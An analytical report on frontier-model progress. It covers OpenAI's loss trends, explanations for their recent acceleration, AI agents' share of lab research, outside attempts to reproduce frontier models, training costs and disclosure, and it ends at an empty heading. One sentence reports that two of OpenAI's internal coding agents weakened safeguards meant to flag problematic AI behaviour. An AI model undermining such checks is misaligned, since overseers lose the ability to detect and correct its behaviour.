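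A fall of 0.022 multiplies perplexity by e^(−0.022), or 0.978, and a fall of 0.156 multiplies it by 0.856. Perplexity was therefore falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

With so few models, estimates of the two slopes and the breakpoint are not very precise. METR now gives a range of four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

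Progress was also less steady than the straight lines suggest. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from April 2026. OpenAI had already reached that loss with an unusually large model, then went back to releasing models that predicted code less well. A graph of the best loss so far would show a drop in early 2025 and little further improvement for about a year.

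### More computation or better methods

With ordinary scaling, steady growth in computation should make the loss fall more and more slowly. If OpenAI's code has an irreducible loss of 0.4 and the combined power is 0.178, as in the newer Chinchilla fit, ten times the computation would lower GPT-4's loss of 0.91 by 0.17, and another factor of ten would lower it by only 0.11 more. If the acceleration is real, either computation grew much faster than before or methods improved.

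How much effective computation the recent fall represents is hard to say. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about a year at the new rate and requires an increase of

((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/0.178)

where E is the irreducible loss. OpenAI hasn't published a value for E, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective computation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4-fold |
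| 0.4 | 7-fold |
| 0.6 | 41-fold |

The exponent comes from general text and may be wrong for code, so these figures are only illustrative. A sevenfold increase could come from seven times as many chips, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 7, or some of each. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much the extra computation explains.

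### Repairs and a backlog of ideas

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives engineering a larger role. In gw's explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied the research that had accumulated. It also had computing capacity that it hadn't yet been able to use for larger pretraining runs. gw cites Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which was long enough for another large training run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months.

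gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, OpenAI is a good example of a laboratory that had ideas it couldn't use until its large runs worked. "Pretraining problems" could mean faulty software, poor data or a badly chosen design, though, and only some of those are systems engineering.

The dates don't fit perfectly. Don't Worry About the Vase says the improvement began with GPT-5.3, but OpenAI released a version of that model at the beginning of February, before Spud. GPT-4.5 also doesn't fit well with the claim that OpenAI couldn't scale pretraining, though perhaps OpenAI could train a larger model but not one efficient enough to build on.

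### AI assistance

AI agents may also have sped up the research. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of tasks of two to four hours without human help in March 2026 and 46 percent by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The loss began to fall faster in February, with models that OpenAI had designed earlier, when its agents were presumably weaker. The agents' help is therefore a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall than of its beginning.

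### A measurement artifact

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. One reason is that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so performance on a code test could improve faster than prediction in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

A change of tokenizer could also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total loss. If o200k needed 5 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference equals about two years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, progress before 2026 looks slower than it was and the acceleration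 looks larger. The change can't explain the steep fall in 2026, though, because it happened in 2024.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, provides some evidence against Ord's point about code. Ivanov computed losses for the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for their tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and it made little difference which one Ivanov used to predict capability. OpenAI's models may differ, since its data are secret.

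OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More computation | Training FLOP for each base model |
| Better methods or data | Small models trained with the 2023 and 2026 recipes at equal FLOP |
| Repairs and a backlog | Dates when OpenAI developed each method, and records of failed runs |
| AI assistance | Records of which improvements agents found or implemented |
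| Artifact | Loss per character on several large datasets, with error margins |

Future models will also help. On gw's account, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research. OpenAI's internal model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki also published the figures to support his proposal that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. He wrote that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it.

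Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares Anthropic's loss curve and welcomes joint measures for controlling the pace of development. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

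According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The contrast may come partly from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This gives gw's account some support, because OpenAI seems to have had a problem that Anthropic did not. But repairs at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic.

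The companies' loss values aren't comparable because they were measured on different datasets. A model with a loss of 0.8 on one company's text could be better or worse than a model with 0.7 on the other's. To set a shared limit, laboratories would have to score their models on the same text and divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. The text would have to be one that no company had trained on, and each company would have to trust whoever held it.

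### What loss leaves out

Kaplan mainly objects that loss measures the model before reinforcement learning. He writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but hardly changed the loss. Reasoning at length doesn't lower the loss either, because the test measures only the probability the model assigns to each token in a text somebody else wrote.

GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, are the clearest example. They have similar losses but very different scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI gives these scores for OpenAI models:

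| Model | Version released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129.25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.63 |

o3 scores nearly 18 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year, so OpenAI made about thirteen months of progress at that rate in five months, with little help from better pretraining.

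The table also shows no sign of a sevenfold acceleration in 2026. The score rose by about 10 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2, and by about 13 points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, though, and GPT-5.5 came out only about two months after the break in the loss trend.

METR's researchers noticed the same discrepancy. Neither ECI nor METR's capability index, MCI, has a break that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe how METR calculates MCI from its tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On December 5, three of them offered a possible explanation in a short research note, which Techkoll summarises. Besides their loss, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improvements in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.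 The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. If better use of long answers drove most progress in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining then accounted for more of it, the scores could rise steadily through both periods.

METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its full reports. The hypothesis fits Epoch AI's observation that three of the four capability measures it examined accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models and began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. Models taking that test have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they may benefit less from newer ways of using tokens.

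Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a fall in loss. A regression on the 19 open-weight models predicted ECI from base-model loss and release date, and explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of that pace (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent) continued without any improvement in loss. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

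Companies under a cap would probably spend more on everything the cap didn't restrict, so the slowdown could be smaller. They might also find ways to raise the loss without making a model worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

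### How OpenAI measures its agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to measure how much of the work behind these models is now done by AI. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announces that it has an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives success rates for different kinds of work.

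To produce these rates, OpenAI estimated how long each assignment would have taken a person, then estimated how often agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes reports the results:

| Work given to agents | Earlier success | Latest success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
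| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August 1 to October 18) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August 1 to October 18) |

These are rates for the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that the choice may have changed between March and October. Suppose agents always complete 60 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If routine tasks rise from 26 to 72 percent of the assignments, the overall rate rises from 23 to 46 percent, although the agents are no better. A shift toward harder tasks would instead hide some of the agents' improvement, and OpenAI's September report describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks.

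Monitoring training runs and writing serving code are both systems engineering, so the gap between 79 and 25 percent is a useful guide to what agents can take over. An agent monitoring a run has to notice problems, while one writing serving code has to make it work correctly and quickly on particular hardware. The 79 percent success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which problems the agents missed. Missing one silent bug, like the one that made SmolLM3's developers discard a trillion tokens of training, could matter more than hundreds of successful checks.

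The 25 percent success rate may understate how useful agents are for serving code, because engineers can easily test several attempts by timing the code and comparing its output with the old version's. If each attempt had an independent 25 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 68 percent with four attempts and 90 percent with eight. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is smaller in practice.

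OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped make token generation more than 20 percent faster. OpenAI's servers used to divide requests into a fixed number of pieces to balance the load across a chip's computing cores. Codex analysed weeks of traffic and wrote rules that adapt the division to the requests. OpenAI says Codex helped a team test ideas faster and identify which optimizations deserved more work, so the speedup would not necessarily count as an unaided success.

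### Anthropic's 26 percent

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

Anthropic's figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46 percent, because OpenAI counts only tasks given to agents, while Anthropic counts all research and development. For example, if OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46 percent of that half, agents would complete 23 percent of the total.

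Any such share also depends on how one weights the work. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 that each take eight hours. Claude then leads 26 percent of the tasks but only 4 percent of the hours. Using models as raters makes it practical to classify a company's work every month, but these raters may share blind spots with the model whose work they rate. Having people rate a sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings would show how large the problem is.

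The rise from under 1 percent is more informative than the exact level if Anthropic rated both months in the same way. It also bears on whether coding agents caused Anthropic's models to improve faster from late 2025, as many people believe. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar, roughly twofold acceleration in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both accelerations if it arrived later at Anthropic. Anthropic's estimate supports this view, since its models began to improve faster before Claude led 1 percent of the work. But agents may still have contributed, because they can help a lot without leading.

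### If agents do the engineering

If agents did nearly all the engineering, its quality could still determine how good the models became, but other parts of research, rather than a shortage of engineers, would limit the pace. Suppose engineering takes 60 percent of the time between an idea and a result, and the rest goes to waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. Agents that made the engineering ten times as fast would make the whole process 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast, and even instant engineering would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

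OpenAI's researchers already seem to value a given percentage of their team's computation more than the same percentage of its headcount. In response to a hypothetical survey question reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up either 30 percent of the team's computation or 40 percent of its headcount to keep the best coding agents.

A simple economic formula shows what these answers imply. Let a team's output be proportional to peopleᵃ × computation^(1 − a). The two sacrifices are equally bad if

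a ln 0.6 = (1 − a) ln 0.7

which gives a = 0.41. Either cut then lowers output by about 19 percent, so having the agents raises output by about 23 percent. This is a rough inference from median answers to a question about an imaginary choice, and it depends on the formula's assumption that doubling both people and computation doubles output.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a higher estimate. He thinks additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computation. He takes this as evidence against the view that growth in computation limits the speed of progress, but thinks such a bottleneck could still appear later. He also allows that scale-dependent methods might slow progress on a fixed number of chips. His estimate assumes that AI labour caused the recent acceleration, and nostalgebraist's argument weakens that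 assumption.

Automated engineering can relieve part of the shortage of computing power. A 20 percent gain in serving speed lets a company meet the same demand with a sixth fewer chips and use the freed chips for experiments. But someone still has to check the code that AI agents write. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

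Running the agents also takes chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million respectively. The lower figure is comparable to the salary in Anthropic's London advertisement for a pretraining engineer. OpenAI can run its own agents for less than list price, but a group outside the leading laboratories would have to pay list price or use weaker models.

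## Attempts to reproduce frontier models from outside

People outside the leading laboratories can't check such figures against internal records, but they can try to build a comparable model. Researchers use the word "reproduction" for several activities that test different claims.

| Activity | What it requires | What success confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a released model | The weights and the test | The model gets the reported score |
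| Retraining | The full code, data and settings | The recipe produces such a model |
| Rebuilding from a paper | The description, plus new code and data | The method works for other people |
| Matching a score by another route | Any method that works | The score is reachable |

Rerunning a trained model costs little, although numerical nondeterminism can change individual answers. Rerunning gives no evidence of how the developers trained the model or what the training cost. Retraining is the best test of the recipe, but it costs about as much as the original run, and few developers publish enough detail for others to attempt it. A failed rebuild is hard to interpret because the developers may have left a step out of the paper or the rebuilders may have introduced a bug.

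### The strongest fully open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the final evaluation. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $2.75 million.

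Their software reached 41 percent utilization, or 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, the main pretraining stage of 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 chip-hours. It took about 977,000, so crashes and other slowdowns accounted for roughly a fifth of the chip time.

Olmo 3.1 Think, a version of Olmo 3 with more reinforcement learning, came out about eight months after Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and is roughly as good. It scores higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1 percent to 70.9) but lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (57.5 percent to 67.3). Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about six times as many tokens. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, argues in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models have to be competitive, and not just replicate models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

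Apertus, a Swiss public project, shows that having chips isn't enough. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 4,096 H200 chips and about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus's 70-billion-parameter model. By the usual rule for estimating training computation, the model used about six times as much as Olmo 3. But before post-training it scores 39.7 on Ai2's mathematics tests, compared with 61.9 for Olmo, and 23.3 on the code tests, compared with 39.7. The comparison favours Olmo somewhat, because Ai2 designed the test suite to guide Olmo's development and Apertus devotes much more of its training to languages other than English.

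Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and its developers now work for the nonprofit Open Athena. They show their experiments while they are running, instead of publishing everything at the end. They also publish a prediction of a large run's loss before starting it, which makes it harder to report only the runs that went well. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1 percent of its predicted loss.

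The same model also shows why software matters. In theory, its training recipe should have been 6.7 times as fast as Marin's earlier dense recipe, but on Google's TPU v4 chips it was only 3.6 times as fast. An outsider who copied the design without suitable software could lose even more of the gain.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Chips | Pretraining FLOP | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 15 trillion | 4,096 H200 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million chip-hours |
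| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | 5.5 trillion | 1,024 H100 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $2.75 million, with post-training |
| Marin Snowball, 2026 | 10 trillion | TPU v4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | – |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | 18 trillion | 768 GB200 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 80 days on donated chips |

Snowball has 67 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and about level with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Snowball had a better average rank than gpt-oss across Marin's tests (8.13 to 8.93, lower is better), but the difference was not statistically significant, which would have required a gap of at least 4.14. Before post-training, Snowball beat Marin's own 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 with a tenth of the computation, so the open projects are improving quickly too.

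Marin 535B finished pretraining on November 5, 2026. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) explains that the team cared more about the utilization it could achieve than about how efficiently the design learned or how fast it ran after training. Every week the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than launching immediately. If the run used 768 individual chips, each did about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, roughly a fifth of a B200's theoretical speed.

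The new Marin model used about three quarters as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost two years earlier, but far less than the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give 86 million chip-hours, compared with Marin's 1.5 million on GB200 chips. A GB200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so by this estimate GPT-4.5 used at least about 25 times as much computation as Marin.

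Other recent open projects are smaller or extend older models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a fully open mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained entirely on AMD chips, which makes it useful for checking whether methods developed on Nvidia hardware also work on AMD's. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes further training of the two original Apertus models on text, images and audio, with about 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, presents five base models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, meant for researchers with modest computing power.

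### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1 from its paper

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. Its paper described the algorithm (GRPO), the reward rules and the order of the training stages. DeepSeek did not release the training problems or code, and the first version of the paper left out many of the settings.

Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to fill the gaps in what DeepSeek had published. In the first stage it completed, the project collected 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's own comparable small model. This confirmed that another model can be trained on R1's answers, but it didn't test the reinforcement learning that had produced R1.

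A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University did test it, in *DAPO* (2025). According to the R1 paper, reinforcement learning had taken a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 47 percent on the 2024 AIME. The team started from the same model, applied plain GRPO and got 30 percent. It then added one change after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
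| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, whatever the answer's length | 42% |
| Replace problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail | 50% |

The last change helps because GRPO learns nothing from problems on which all attempts get the same score, and such problems take up more of each batch as the model improves.

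The finished recipe beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, and the team published its code and data. The team's first attempt had scored 17 points below DeepSeek's, which gives some idea of how much a capable team couldn't work out from the R1 paper. Reaching 50 percent doesn't prove that DeepSeek used the same fixes. The experiment also used a model about a twentieth the size of the one behind R1, so it avoided most of the problems of running reinforcement learning on a large cluster.

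The choice of Qwen adds another uncertainty because Alibaba hasn't published the model's training data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that a base model may already have been trained on the test problems, in which case meaningless rewards can improve its scores as much as correct ones. They therefore released a version of the experiment that starts from Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and removed reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with that data.

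### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can match a score without reproducing the method behind it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 16 attempts during reinforcement learning, it has a 1.6 percent chance of finding a solution, and if they all fail it learns nothing from the problem. A developer who has a correct solution from a stronger model can train on every token of it, without repeating the search that the stronger model's developer carried out.

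The R1 paper compares two ways of training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 47 percent, while training on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1 raised it to 72.6 percent. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that the developer had mastered reinforcement learning, even though the model with that score was trained without it.

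Companies don't always announce that they have used distillation. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the web is full of AI-written text that could have the same effect. Even the fully open Olmo 3 was post-trained partly on other models' outputs, as Interconnects acknowledges, so Ai2's $2.75 million doesn't cover everything that went into the model.

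### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek gave the cost of training V3 as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek said in its report that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek gave an even narrower figure of $294,000 for training R1, which excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 started from.

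Epoch AI gauged how much the excluded work might cost by comparing companies' total spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs.

| Company | Yearly R&D computation | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar spent on a final run, these companies spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. DeepSeek hasn't published its proportions, but as an illustration, if they were similar, V3's $5.6 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million for computation.

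OpenAI's total is partly an assumption. News reports put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training computation and $1 billion for research computation, with the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Assuming three years would lower the share for final runs to about 8 percent, and assuming one would raise it to about 12 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess. MiniMax's share is less certain, because about 40 percent of its estimated training computation went to one video model whose cost could be from $5 million to $51 million.

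These ratios can also exaggerate the cost of a single model, because some experiments help later models too. Followers can also skip many of the dead ends, so Epoch AI expected them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai didn't, and data from three companies isn't enough to tell how much cheaper it is to follow.

Public projects also use more compute than their final results reflect, though on a smaller scale. Training one set of the models in *Pythia* (2023), an early fully open family, took 136,070 chip-hours. The researchers trained two sets on different versions of the data and then had to retrain both, which brought the total to 544,280. The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, took about 34,000 chip-hours, but preliminary work and failed jobs raised the total to 51,000.

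Marin's records show that the extra work included training just over 1,000 small models to choose the data mixture for one large run (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). For Snowball, Marin's developers made more than 100 post-trained versions, only 14 of which are part of the released model's ancestry. Somebody who repeated only the successful steps would avoid most of that expense, but the original developers couldn't have known in advance which steps would succeed.

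Ai2's figure is also incomplete. The 56 days don't include the work of developing the recipe, which its researchers did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. They also don't include the 21 additional days of reinforcement learning, on 224 chips, that produced the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1. At $2 per chip-hour, this additional training adds about $226,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* mistakenly lists the cost of Olmo 3.1 as $2.75 million, which leaves out the additional training.

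### Knowledge that papers leave out

A team that rebuilds a model also needs people who can tell when a run is going wrong. Before the launch of Marin 535B, Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought of. The team therefore used the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch, and Dial looked through many graphs without searching for anything in particular.

This revealed a numerical error in a calculation spread across several chips. In about one run in ten, the parameters of the model's last layer collapsed roughly once every 10,000 steps. A short test would usually have missed the error. The full run lasted about 390,000 steps, so an affected run could have had about 39 collapses.

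Another problem appeared only when the learning rate for the model's token table was raised. At the planned setting, the largest spike in the gradient was about 6 times the median, which looked harmless. With a rate 20 percent higher, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and with a rate 40 percent higher, it was about 700 times. Most papers would report the setting that worked without mentioning how close it was to one that didn't. A team that rebuilt the model with a slightly different size or batch size could easily find that the reported setting no longer worked.

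Marin is a partial exception because it publishes such findings as they happen. Few companies would do so, and much of this knowledge probably moves between them when employees change jobs. It is less clear how many people a run needs. One person kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). But the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and Marin's developers fixed this by changing the recipe mid-run. By the time of the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin's full-time staff had grown from one to ten.

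### Computing power at universities

Most academic researchers can't attempt anything close to this. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, who typically had access to between one and eight GPUs at a time. They also found that, by combining existing methods for saving memory and time, four GPUs could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days. The original run took 64 GPUs about three days, so theirs needed about a third of the GPU-hours with the same settings.

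Some universities have since acquired much larger clusters, but a single project can rarely use a whole one. Stanford University's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026) announces the first dedicated large run on the university's Marlowe cluster, which reserved 192 H100 chips for one team for 30 days. The team was training a 32-billion-parameter world model, which predicts what would happen in a scene under different conditions. At the 45 percent utilization the team had reached in a trial, the month would provide about 2.2 × 10²³ useful FLOP, a fifteenth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

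Marin 535B depended on computing time donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) argues that most academic groups, and even most companies, cannot train models near the frontier. Projects that rely on donated computing time cannot plan training runs beyond their next donation.

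According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million in 2025 to build open AI infrastructure for science, and the first systems came online in May 2026. That sum would pay for Olmo 3's 56-day training run 55 times. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, and at that rate it spends $152 million in a little over a day. Public programs on this scale can support careful research on how models learn, but they are too small to let universities check frontier training runs by repeating them.

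### What developers disclose

More disclosure would make rebuilding cheaper, but companies have been disclosing less. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates companies out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data and training computation were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025).

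Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. It used new criteria that year, as Stanford HAI points out, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Individual companies also did worse. Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same 24 questions about pretraining to 41 models or groups of models, which avoided the problem of changing criteria.

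| Group | Number | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.2 | 1–10 |
| Fully open | 14 | 16.1 | 14–18 |

None of the open-weight models came with training code or enough information to reconstruct the data. Newer models often scored lower than their predecessors. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points to 3 over successive releases, even though its recent reports describe its training software in great detail. An outside engineer can learn a lot about running a cluster from those reports, but can't learn what text to train on.

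The criteria are strict, so an entry can score low even if it disclosed some of the relevant information. Only two of the 41 entries got credit for disclosing the computation used in final training. Some of the others gave chip-hours but didn't adequately explain how they had counted them. Olmo 3 lost that point but gained others, and its total stayed at 17. No entry fully disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests. Outsiders can't measure that overlap for an open-weight model, because they don't have the training data.

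### How quickly others catch up

Other companies have reached similar scores despite the secrecy and scale of frontier research. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available within a year, based on how quickly models small enough for a personal computer caught up. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Nvidia, which sells the hardware needed to run it, calls the model near-frontier. MiniMax and Z.ai compete in this market while spending 20 to 35 times less on research computation than OpenAI did in 2024.

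Fully open projects lag further behind, but they are also improving. When Ai2 released the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in March 2025, Lambert put the gap between open-source and closed models at about 18 months, according to The Decoder. Feuer's figure of nine to fifteen months for Snowball isn't directly comparable, because it is the lag behind open-weight models of similar size, which themselves trail the best closed models.

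Open-weight developers often come close to frontier results, which they shouldn't be able to do if those results depended on a secret nobody else could find. This is good evidence that secrecy and scale mostly delay others. It also counts against a strong version of the engineering claim, in which only a few laboratories have the skill to train such models, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba evidently have it too.

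But these companies aren't typical outsiders, because they have large clusters, experienced engineers and budgets far beyond any university's. They also mostly match the leading models' scores using their own methods, sometimes including training on those models' answers, so their success doesn't confirm what OpenAI or Anthropic reports about its methods. This training, called distillation, requires access to the leading models, so outsiders couldn't use it to learn from a model that a laboratory kept for internal use.

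### The US rule on remote access to chips

A recent change in US policy may show how much catching up depends on access to chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed restrictions on exporting Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Chinese laboratories could also use more advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad.

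A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this second route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

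That estimate supports the view that a chip shortage delays followers without stopping them. It comes from a company with an interest in the rule, and much depends on how many licences the US government grants. An additional six-month delay would still matter, because at their recent pace the best models would gain about 8 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time.

Engineers can make up for some of the loss, as DeepSeek's did with the H800, but utilization limits how much. A company that runs at 40 percent utilization and loses half of its chips would have to reach 80 percent to do the same amount of useful training, well above the 30 to 55 percent that large runs have typically achieved. It could also cut back on experiments to protect its final runs, but then it would have to rely more on methods that other laboratories had already tested and published.

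## How engineering changes test scores, and who can check them

Most outsiders can't retrain a frontier model, but they can run a released one through a test. Two careful testers may still get different scores for the same model. In many tests, the model now has a computer and can write, run and correct programs over many turns. The score then depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, prompts, time limits and machine resources. The tester's budget and the software that serves the model also affect the score.

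### Memory limits

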